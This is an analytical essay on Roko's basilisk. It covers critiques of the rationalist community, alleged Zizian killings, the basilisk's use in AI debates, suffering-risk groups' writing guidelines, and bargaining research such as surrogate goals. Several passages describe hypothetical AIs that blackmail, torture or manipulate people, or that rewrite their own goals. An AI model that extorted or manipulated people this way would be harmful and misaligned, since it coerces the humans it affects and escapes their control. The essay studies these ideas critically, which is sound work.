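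Chivers is a sympathetic author, but the threat seems worse in his account of the thought experiment than in Roko's original. In his version, the AI threatens to torture a copy of your mind "for billions of subjective years", while Roko wrote only of a "living hell".

Adam Becker is much less sympathetic. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) argues that Silicon Valley's plans to escape death, build superintelligent AI and grow without limit are really about power. Karpf, in *Book Review*, recommends the book because it documents how technology billionaires and thinkers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom support each other. Karpf thinks some ideas deserve attention only because "people with way too much power listen" to the people who have them. Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* adds that Becker covers eugenics, racism and sexism among rationalists and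 effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good.

This is essentially the complaint about money and morality that Auerbach made in Slate in 2014, with another decade of evidence behind it. It doesn't depend on the basilisk, because the billionaires would have made their donations even if Roko had never posted anything, and a reader could still check who gave what to whom. Becker also did some of his reporting in person, visiting Trajan House, a building in Oxford associated with effective altruism. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who summarised each chapter, in *More Everything Forever a new book critique of EA*, had expected "the now familiar leftist critique" and felt that Becker had delivered it, though that doesn't address whether the critique is right.

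Of the three, only Sandifer builds her case around the basilisk, and her kind of evidence is the least useful for finding out how ordinary LessWrong users reacted to it. Becker is the better source on whether rationalists are too close to rich people, and Chivers on what they are like to talk to.

### Deference and abstract argument

The stronger criticisms don't depend on anyone having believed Roko's argument. LessWrong existed to help people reason well, but when an alarming argument appeared there, the site's founder decided that nobody should discuss it, and the ban lasted five years. At least one user who had never read the argument was glad to be spared it. The founder had also invented the decision theory that the argument borrowed and written the plan that it criticised. In an ordinary academic field, other people would have made the decision.

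The critics' other charge is that rationalists trust abstract reasoning too much. The basilisk argument rests on at least four premises, according to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, and its conclusion is absurd to a typical person. Most people who concluded that an unbuilt computer might torture them over a donation would decide that a premise was wrong, even if they couldn't say which. Roko instead looked for a cheap way to satisfy the AI, and Yudkowsky worried that somebody might repair the argument. A critic can add that rationalists apply the same habits to bigger questions, such as what a superintelligence will want and how much money people should spend on the answer, so if the habits are bad, those conclusions are suspect too.

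The community's reply is that very few members accepted the argument and that outsiders kept it alive. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Bensinger pointed out that anyone with a few karma points (votes from other users) could post on LessWrong, so an argument's appearance there was not evidence of what other users thought of it. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko’s basilisk* describes the argument as broadly rejected, and only about one in twenty of those who answered the question in the 2016 survey called it correct. RationalWiki and journalists, meanwhile, kept retelling it, so on this view the community has been held responsible for years for one user's argument that most users thought was wrong.

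This answers the claim that rationalists believed in the basilisk. It is a weaker answer to the charge of deference, because a person can think an argument is wrong and still stop discussing it when the founder says so. It also doesn't matter here who kept the story alive, since a story that gossips spread for bad reasons may still be revealing.

A better reply to the charge of deference is that the silence on LessWrong is poor evidence that users respected the decision, because moderators were deleting the comments of people who disobeyed. In December 2010, some users accused Yudkowsky of censorship on his own website, and one tried to punish him for it, which obedient followers don't usually do. The critics can fairly answer that the protests didn't end the ban, but this shows Yudkowsky's power as a moderator, and owners of ordinary internet forums have the same power even over users who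 can't stand them.

The charge of overconfidence has more merit, though the ban is odd evidence for it. Yudkowsky banned the subject because he was not certain that his theory could handle blackmail. If he had been, he could have published a refutation and left the post up. His mistake was to assume that an unsolved problem in decision theory was likely enough to hurt somebody to justify banning discussion of it on a public forum. Some people on LessWrong shared his worry without accepting Roko's conclusion, since more respondents to the 2016 survey saw a danger in the decision theory than called the argument correct.

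The episode is reasonably good evidence about Yudkowsky in 2010 and the people who took the danger seriously at the time, but weak evidence about the rationalist community of 2026, which has many more groups and leaders, and many members who probably joined after the ban had lapsed. Critics also chose this post because it was the strangest thing on the site. A fair test would take a lot of work, because it would mean reading a few hundred ordinary posts and checking how often users deferred to Yudkowsky or accepted a silly conclusion.

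### The Zizians

The most serious attempt to connect the basilisk to real events concerns the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community. Investigators have connected the group's associates to six violent deaths, including those of two associates. The name comes from Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom reporters usually describe as the leader. The so-called Zizians don't use the name, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group.

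LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work with effective altruists and rationalists. She fell out with two of their main institutions, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. She accused them of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donors' money and ignoring the welfare of animals. CFAR stopped inviting her to its events. In 2019 she and three others, some of them in robes and masks, protested at a CFAR gathering in the Californian woods, and police arrested them.

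The deaths came later.

| Who died | What the authorities allege | The case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | A group stabbed Curtis Lind, their landlord in Vallejo, California. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian | Two alleged attackers face a murder charge, on the theory that their attack led to her death. Trial due in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle murdered them at their home in Pennsylvania, and did not act alone | Prosecutors charged her in June 2026 |
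| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | A 22-year-old data scientist killed him to stop him testifying about the earlier attack | Prosecutors have charged the data scientist with murder |
| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut opened fire when Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, stopped her car in Vermont. Maland and her passenger, Bauckholt, died in the shootout | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

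No trial over any of these deaths seems to have reached a verdict. Prosecutors took three and a half years to bring a murder charge in the Zajko case. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported that the shooting took place on the daughter's 30th birthday. The Vermont case has also been slow. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer complained that he had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it, and he feared that officers might delete recordings from their personal phones, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). In late September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that the judge planned to supervise the sharing of evidence herself and that another hearing was set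 for 23 November.

LaSota does not appear to face a charge over any of the deaths. She is charged in federal court with having guns and ammunition while she was a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and she has pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 a judge agreed to have experts assess whether she was fit to stand trial. Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that, by 12 November, she was going to act as her own lawyer.

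### What LaSota wrote about basilisks

A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* says the idea "heavily influenced" the Zizians, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests.

LaSota described on her blog a long period of "suffering from Basilisks", the phrase that people quote. *The Zizians*, an anonymous warning that someone in or near the community published after the 2019 protest, reproduces it. Its author, Mojave, wanted to stop people from joining LaSota and called her "a master manipulator", so the source is hostile. But it predates the killings, so Mojave wasn't looking for something to explain them.

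LaSota's phrase is plural, and LessWrong users apply "basilisk" to many frightening ideas, so she may have had several threats in mind, including Roko's. The phrase describes fear, which places her among the readers whom the idea distressed, along with the people who emailed RationalWiki. Nobody suggests that the other distressed readers were dangerous.

Mojave goes further and says that LaSota dealt with the fear by trying to become a basilisk herself. As evidence, Mojave says LaSota supposedly wanted "Nuremberg Trials" after the arrival of superintelligence to punish people for eating meat. Mojave acknowledges that LaSota did not write about this publicly, so the claim rests on Mojave's word. A pamphlet for the 2019 protest, which is easier to check, attacked Yudkowsky for offering a choice between extinction and utopia, and said that good "will destroy hell and punish all those who would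 build it". Mojave interpreted the builders of hell as non-vegans who wanted a superintelligence, because an AI with ordinary human values might let animal suffering continue.

That is a punishment scenario, and the protesters aimed it at much the same people as Roko's, those working on AI. But Roko's AI punishes people to raise money, whereas the pamphlet's writers threatened punishment for what they considered a terrible crime. LaSota valued animals so highly that she agonised in a blog post over killing four ants in her bathtub. She would have had a reason to condemn meat-eaters even if she had never heard of Roko.

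Mojave puts more weight on functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with his colleague Nate Soares as a successor to timeless decision theory. LaSota and her friends concluded from it that one should never surrender, because nobody gains by threatening a person who always fights back bitterly. This is close to the standard answer to the basilisk, which is to ignore the threat.

It costs nothing to ignore an AI that doesn't exist. It may cost a great deal to ignore a police officer. Suppose a police force gains 5 units whenever someone complies with an order and loses 1 whenever it has to use force. If 95 people in every 100 comply, its policy is worth

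95 × 5 − 5 × 1 = 470 units,

and the five people who will never surrender give it no reason to stop. It wouldn't change its policy even if it could recognise them in advance, because letting them off would encourage everyone else to resist. Mojave makes roughly this objection in words, saying that the group ignored differences in power and that refusing to surrender to a much stronger opponent leads to jail or death.

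Mojave only speculated that the no-surrender rule explained why the protesters screamed at police in 2019, though, and nobody has shown that it explains a killing. The one motive in the table above, stopping a witness from testifying, is an ordinary motive for murder. Obeying the basilisk would not have given anyone a reason to kill a landlord, somebody's parents or a border guard, since none of these deaths could have made a superintelligence arrive sooner. People who believe that the fate of the world depends on them may come to accept things that others would not, and something like this may have happened here. But that belief was common in the community long before Roko's post and doesn't depend on it.

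The best-known reporting on the group is more careful than the Wikipedia sentence. Ratliff (2025), in *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians*, an article for Wired, introduces most of the people involved as idealists who wanted to do as much good as possible. He leaves open whether the violence happened despite those aims or in pursuit of them. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which recommends the online version of the article, lists Roko's basilisk with timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism" among the terms that make the group so hard to explain. It also quotes Ratliff comparing the story itself to a basilisk, because anyone who looked into it became trapped in its world. His comparison describes obsessive reporting well but doesn't explain the deaths.

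Reporters had good reasons to mention the rationalist community. LaSota had read LessWrong avidly, and the data scientist accused of killing Lind dictated a letter to Yudkowsky from jail, claiming to be a former follower. (Yudkowsky refused to read it because he thought crime shouldn't earn anyone an audience.) Readers needed to know where these people had met and where they got their vocabulary, but also that CFAR had shut LaSota out, and that a warning about her was circulating, years before most readers heard her name. Headlines that mention the basilisk make that earlier response easy to miss.

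### The basilisk in arguments about AI

The basilisk also comes up in current arguments about AI because of its association with Yudkowsky. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes Carl Brown at length. Brown responds to the book by bringing up the basilisk and pointing out that it came from Yudkowsky's website.

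This is a poor argument against the book. Yudkowsky didn't write Roko's post, and Brown himself mentions that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. Roko's scenario also gives people a reason to build the AI as quickly as they can, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superhuman AI at all. The book's conclusion doesn't rely on acausal threats either, since an AI could wipe out humanity without blackmailing anyone beforehand. Other critics have complained that the book offers parables where it should offer evidence, and whether or not they are right, their objection addresses what the book says.

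Brown would have a better point if he used the basilisk only to question Yudkowsky's judgement, since someone who handled a forum post so badly might be wrong about larger things. Even then, it would be a reason to check Yudkowsky's arguments carefully, and many people who worry about AI have never relied on him.

Other writers use the same story against people who are enthusiastic about AI. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko’s basilisk* (2025) is about technology leaders who have little use for traditional religion but could support "a god we can build", one that knows what is best for us and may save us from death. Critics can use the basilisk against both those who fear AI and those who are enthusiastic about it because Roko's donors feared what a superintelligence might do and were also paying to have one built.

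Lawfare, a site about law and national security, uses the basilisk more neutrally. It says Yudkowsky and other rationalists first hoped to make future AIs serve human interests, but grew pessimistic as they came to think AIs would be better at manipulating people than people would be at controlling AIs. It then offers the "notorious" basilisk as an example of rationalist thinking. The example suits the theme, since Roko's AI manipulates people before it exists. But in Lawfare's version, anyone who knew about future AI and did less than everything to bring it about faces eternal torment, and readers could easily think rationalists believe this.

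Nobody seems to have counted how often writers use the basilisk in each of these ways. Mockery from 2025 and 2026 is easy to find, aimed at both fear of AI and faith in it. Neutral explanations are also common, mostly in articles about the rationalists or about strange thought experiments. Writers who offer the basilisk as a serious reason to worry about AI are much harder to find. People who do worry about AI have plenty of other arguments, and starting with this one would invite ridicule. A search for the word can't show what share of all writing about AI risk mentions the basilisk, because it finds only the articles that do.

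## What suffering-risk organisations say about sensationalism and ridicule

Critics who bring up the basilisk to mock worries about AI usually have Yudkowsky in mind, and he writes mostly about extinction. The joke is more awkward for people who study suffering risks, because their subject includes threats from powerful AIs and the suffering of simulated minds. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing these risks.

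Two organisations specialise in suffering risks. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which until 2020 was the Foundational Research Institute, the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation. The other is the Center for Reducing Suffering, founded by Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, according to Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*.

Neither organisation seems to have published anything about what it learned from the basilisk. The basilisk's name doesn't appear in the institute's best-known talk, in the guidelines its staff wrote for authors, or in the Center for Reducing Suffering's invitation to its 2026 course. But Vinding and the essayist Brian Tomasik have each published so much about suffering that either may have mentioned it somewhere.

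These researchers may think the argument is too weak to discuss, or they may not want their names associated with it. Either way, it would be a mistake to attribute their caution to the basilisk, because they give other reasons for being cautious.

Most of the people who draw lessons from Roko's basilisk by name are forum users, and they disagree. One LessWrong user compares knowing that others might manipulate us to a sharp knife, and the decision theory that protects us to knife safety. The user thinks the basilisk does more harm than good, because many people are eager to hear about knives but few want the safety lesson. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor had heard similar ideas from two friends who thought of them independently. The contributor argues that such ideas will come up anyway, and that the first person to raise them may care less about preventing harm.

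Another LessWrong user points out that a hostile AI with enough power could torture people without any acausal reasoning. S-risk researchers mostly write about this kind of danger, and none of the objections to Roko's argument rule it out.

### Daniel's answer to "this is absurd"

*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), the published version of a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, begins with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is a copy of a human mind, running on a small egg-shaped computer, and a man called Matt wants her to operate her owner's smart home. When she refuses, Matt speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

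Like Roko's AI, Matt torments someone to get obedience. But he can talk to Greta, and he punishes her for a refusal he has just heard, so nobody has to predict anything. Hearing about her also puts the audience in no danger. Daniel immediately told them that the story was virtually certain not to come true in that form.

Even so, when the talk appeared on LessWrong, one reader complained about the opening. They said they had to scroll a very long way to find out what an s-risk was, and had lost interest by then because they thought fiction was a poor guide to the future. The poster then added a definition at the top.

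Daniel admitted that his own first reaction had been "this is absurd." He replied that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate events that have never happened. This is partly true, but a vivid example can also make an event seem *more* likely than it is, and Daniel had just shown his audience one. The basilisk is also unprecedented, but that is no reason to believe in it.

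Daniel did better when he described how an s-risk might come about. He relied on two technologies that people already had other reasons to expect, superintelligent AI and artificial sentience (software that can feel). The first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone they were suffering, and their makers might run enormous numbers of them without noticing. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might run simulations full of sentient beings for research. Agents competing for the same resources might hurt each other even if all of them disliked suffering. Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose ultimate goal was to cause suffering, and he pointed out that factory farming and most wars don't come from evil intent either.

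Daniel most wanted his audience to remember one thing about probability: "This is not Pascal's wager!" He argued that Pascal's hell came from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, so there was no good reason to think it more likely than a rival hell. Worries about s-risks, by contrast, draw on science and on general knowledge of how the world works. The basilisk is open to the same objection as Pascal's wager, because an AI that punishes people for helping it is about as plausible as one that punishes them for not helping. The worry about sentient software is much less open to it, because it is hard to think of an equally likely catastrophe that would result from checking whether programs can suffer.

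Daniel also warned against arguing that because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them must be the best thing to do. It also matters how likely a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying. Someone frightened by the basilisk tends to skip these questions and judge how much attention the punishment deserves only by how terrible it would be.

He was less careful about how probable s-risks are. He said that they were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worried about extinction but not s-risks had the burden of proof. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours says the same about outcomes worse than extinction. This doesn't quite contradict Daniel, because his category included more than the worst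 cases. But by these later estimates, someone who left the talk thinking that hellish futures were about as likely as extinction would have been wrong.

Finally, Daniel accepted that people might find s-risks too weird to support, but he pointed out that ten years earlier nearly everyone had ridiculed or dismissed worries about superintelligent AI, or had confused them with *The Terminator*, and that Bill Gates was now endorsing a book about them. His example shows that a subject can recover from ridicule if it has good arguments behind it, but that doesn't make ridicule a good sign, and the basilisk still hasn't recovered after 16 years.

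### Baumann's book and the 2026 course

The publisher's description of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* also opens with fiction, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as well as *Black Mirror*, followed by the question of what we could do if such worst cases might become real. The book's stated focus is on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable", which excludes much of what makes the basilisk entertaining.

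In *New book on s-risks* (2022), Baumann wrote that his book was mainly for longtermist effective altruists, who give great weight to the distant future. He wasn't trying to reach people who had read about the basilisk in Slate. He also said that nobody had yet written a single comprehensive introduction to s-risks. The book is only 105 pages long, according to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), and the electronic version is free.

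The Center for Reducing Suffering's table of contents for the book lists three middle chapters whose titles are questions. The questions are whether we should focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering, and on worst-case outcomes. The next chapter is about cognitive biases. A reader who answers "no" to any of the three questions has a reason to stop reading, and a writer trying to frighten people would not give them one.

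Baumann took a similar approach in late 2025, when he invited people to apply for a six-week online course. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, he concedes that s-risks are speculative, but objects to dismissing them as "crazy science fiction". His examples include a global dictatorship that nobody can escape or reform, and competition between AI systems that leads to coercion or retaliation. He adds that most dystopias would not count as s-risks, because the suffering would also have to be astronomical in scale, for instance by spreading to other planets.

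Baumann suggests several objections for participants to discuss, such as whether the more speculative scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging. Participants may also decide that s-risks are too unlikely or too hard to prevent to be a priority, but he argues that people can reach this conclusion only after carefully considering the different routes to a worst-case outcome and the possible countermeasures.

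That is reasonable to ask of people who have signed up for a course, but not of everyone else, because nobody has time to study every proposed catastrophe before deciding to work on something else. It may even be bad advice for an anxious person. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon suggests finding something else interesting to think about.

### The guidelines of 2019

The most detailed advice on how to write about terrible futures came from Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*. They were mainly afraid of violence. They thought that people became dangerous if they held three beliefs together:

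- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should do whatever maximises value from one's own narrow point of view, even against common sense and the wishes of nearly everyone else.
- One should take one's ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who believed all this might conclude that human extinction would be good and try to help bring it about. The foundation already argued against the second belief. It didn't want to discourage the third, which it considered a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked writers to do less to promote the first. Vollmer and colleagues said they knew of no case of aggression.

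Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future might be overall. They said anyone who did write about the larger question should include some of the best arguments against their own view, even where an academic journal wouldn't expect it. They also advised writers to promote compromise between people with different values, and to use graphic descriptions of suffering or dystopias only in context and where the main point depends on them. They worried that such passages could lead to rash decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely a particular outcome was.

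Their checklist tells writers to imagine their "least sophisticated reader", and elsewhere they ask writers to consider how others might garble the message when passing it on. This would have been good advice for anyone writing about the basilisk. It began as a threat to some donors, but within a few years people were describing it as eternal torture for everyone who had heard of it.

Vollmer and colleagues had in mind a reader who might do something terrible, and they didn't discuss ordinary distress, such as losing sleep. That gap is strange given the basilisk's history, because LessWrong's moderators still hear from frightened readers, while Vollmer and colleagues had no example of a violent one.

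In a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who mainly worry about extinction to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future with a great deal of suffering. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours and Nick Bostrom endorsed the document. Beckstead suggested discussing ways to prevent astronomical harms only with receptive audiences, such as people already open to unusual ideas.

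Both documents tell writers to put honesty before cooperation when the two conflict. Beckstead adds that nobody should treat an idea as more plausible than they think it is, or give space to hypotheses they consider too implausible to discuss. A writer who followed that rule could explain the basilisk as internet history but couldn't present it as a danger.

The foundation planned to review its guidelines at the end of 2020. Neither document seems to have had a new public edition since, so it is unclear how many people still follow them.

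### From threats to bargaining

At about the same time, the Effective Altruism Foundation was shifting its work. After feedback from other effective altruists, it had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks. It based its plans for 2020 on a research agenda titled "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", written mainly by Jesse Clifton, who was then finishing a doctorate in statistics.

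The agenda's premise is that powerful AIs, or people using them, might threaten the things that altruists care about, and that this could be among the largest sources of expected suffering. But its example of a dangerous threat is the Cold War, and most of the research it proposes would make sense to an economist unfamiliar with LessWrong. The topics include how an AI could make a commitment that others would believe, how AIs might settle a dispute without a destructive fight, and how the people supervising them would behave. Researchers can also study simple versions of these problems by having present-day AI systems play games in which everyone does better by cooperating.

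Some of the ideas behind the basilisk remain in this work. The final part of the agenda covers acausal reasoning, and the foundation gave a grant to Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about "commitment races", in which each side has a strong reason to commit itself before the other does, and the haste may end in disaster. The researchers used the language of bargaining because they wanted AI researchers to work with them, and AI researchers were more likely to be interested in problems they could recognise. Nothing suggests that the aim was to get away from the basilisk.

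One proposal in the agenda is to give an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from things that matter. Baumann has written several essays about it. Suppose an AI runs a chain of hospitals, and a blackmailer threatens to hurt patients unless it pays. Its designers could make it exactly as averse to the manufacture of purple cubes as it is to the harm to those patients. The blackmailer could then get the same money by threatening to make purple cubes. If the AI refused and the blackmailer carried out that threat, no patients would be hurt.

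Whether the blackmailer would switch depends on the payoffs. Suppose the blackmailer gains 5 units if the AI pays, which it does with probability *q*, and loses 1 unit by hurting patients.

| What the blackmailer threatens | Cost of carrying it out | Average return if the AI pays half the time | The threat is profitable if *q* is above | If the AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | Patients suffer |
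| Cubes at the same cost | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | Nobody suffers |
| Cubes at half the cost | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1/11 | Nobody suffers |

If the cubes cost the blackmailer as much as the original threat, he has no reason to prefer them. Making them cheaper gives him a reason, but it also makes it profitable to blackmail an AI that pays only one time in ten. The hospitals might therefore face more threats and lose more money. That is probably worth accepting if the alternative is torture, but less so if the original threat was minor.

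The scheme has other difficulties. An AI that hates purple cubes too little gives the blackmailer a reason to go back to threatening patients, while one that hates them too much may neglect patients to shut down cube factories. The scheme also requires the blackmailer to know about the goal and believe the AI has it, and the AI to keep it. An AI that can rewrite itself might decide that caring about purple cubes is silly. Nor does the scheme stop a sadist, who wants to hurt the patients anyway.

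Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the bargaining would have gone. On its 2026 page *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that Clifton's agenda continues to influence its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements, and lists plans for 2027.

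Telling readers that an AI may punish them is very different from giving them the hospital example. In that example, the AI's designers are the ones who can do something about the threat, and understanding it helps them protect the patients. Readers have no reason to wonder whether learning about surrogate goals was a mistake. In Roko's story, understanding the threat puts readers in danger, and their only ways out are to hand over money or buy a lottery ticket.

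The subject is still grim, and one person who read the foundation's plans on the Effective Altruism Forum called the passage about threats "pretty horrifying". The same discussion went on to technical questions about artificial sentience, such as whether suffering programs could run on ordinary computers. Discussions of the basilisk can also become technical, but they often turn to whether the person asking is doomed.

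### The charge of secrecy

Critics of LessWrong's ban may find parts of the 2019 guidelines familiar. Vollmer and colleagues wanted readers to ask permission before sharing the document. They also suggested that researchers could circulate risky material among themselves as private files, and said the foundation had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. In 2019 the foundation shared nine unpublished articles and working papers with attendees of its workshops, and admitted that it had published less research than it intended.

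The harshest critic was Knutsson (2019), a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute who was by then a doctoral student in Stockholm. He accused the foundation of helping to suppress pessimistic ideas about ethics. He received both sets of guidelines in July 2019. That month the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, awarded the foundation $1 million over two years. Beckstead, who worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, was one of the two people who investigated the grant.

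Beckstead had argued in his doctoral thesis that the future could be astronomically valuable. The foundation's guidelines discouraged promoting nearly the opposite view and suggested citing his thesis. Knutsson also reports being told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, then asked whether Knutsson had thought of changing the title or abstract of "The World Destruction Argument", a paper that a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges let the matter drop. Knutsson later asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy referred him to its public page about the grant, which didn't answer the question, and Knutsson says Torges replied that he couldn't share anything further.

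Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the whole motive. He argues that classical utilitarianism has long faced the objection that it could justify killing everybody and replacing them with happier beings, yet several people who endorsed Beckstead's document had promoted similar theories without comparable warnings. He is right that pessimists aren't the only ones whose views can lead to alarming conclusions. But Beckstead also asked his own side to cite work on moral uncertainty and on the dangers of acting alone, so the caution wasn't entirely one-sided.

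The foundation published both documents in December 2019 and acknowledged that it should have done so sooner and asked for feedback more systematically. It also mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant as an example of the interest from major funders that it expected the guidelines to bring. That confirms a connection between the guidelines and the grant, though it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition. Spread evenly over two years, the grant would have covered about half of the foundation's $994,000 budget for 2020.

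The foundation's defence is fairly strong if its actions are compared with what happened in 2010. Nobody deleted Knutsson's paper or stopped him from criticising the guidelines, the foundation explained what it was afraid of, and the secrecy lasted months rather than five years. The foundation's advice was to add counterarguments and leave out gory details, which a writer can do without hiding anything.

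However, the foundation's approach was harder to check than Yudkowsky's. LessWrong's users knew that a post had disappeared, and some had kept copies. A young researcher who quietly drops a subject because the main funder seems to dislike it leaves little evidence. Knutsson couldn't show that this had happened to anyone, but the refusal to answer his questions made his suspicions more reasonable.

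A more recent dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum is closer to Roko's case than Knutsson's, which was about pessimism, because it concerns threats. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* responds to people who say that public discussion of s-risks might give a superintelligence ideas. It compares this to a snail worrying about introducing humans to slime. It argues that drug cartels and authoritarian governments already threaten people with torture, that a superintelligence would have read the whole internet anyway, and that open discussion could bring in more people to work on the problem.

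The snail comparison is a good answer to the worry about giving an AI ideas, but in 2010 Yudkowsky worried that people might give it a *motive*. An AI that already knows about torture might still lack a reason to threaten anyone. His later point that nobody knows enough to become a target is a better answer to the worry about motive.

The author also argues that threats against simulated people would fail, since a president who heard one would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat. That may be true of presidents, but Clifton's agenda is partly about threats against AI systems, and an AI that cared about simulated people might take such a threat very seriously.

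A commenter on the post recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. The commenter thought the arguments had some merit, but suggested taking the post down until the author had discussed it privately with people who were more worried. The reason was the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that something is safe to publish, and any one of them can publish it, the chance that somebody does is

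1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The calculation assumes that the ten people make their mistakes independently, and it also applies to blocking publication. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that something is dangerous, and any one of them can block it, the chance that they suppress something harmless is also about 65%. The curse is a good reason to ask other people before publishing, but it doesn't justify giving the most anxious person a veto. It also matters less when the idea is already public, and the idea of threatening people with torture has been public for several thousand years.

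The commenter also made an argument that is harder to answer, that public debates about whether to discuss a dangerous subject will tend to favour openness because people who think it is dangerous won't explain why in public. The author replied that there had already been private conversations and that none of the arguments had been convincing. Other readers couldn't judge this because they hadn't heard the arguments. LessWrong's newcomers had been in much the same position in the autumn of 2010.
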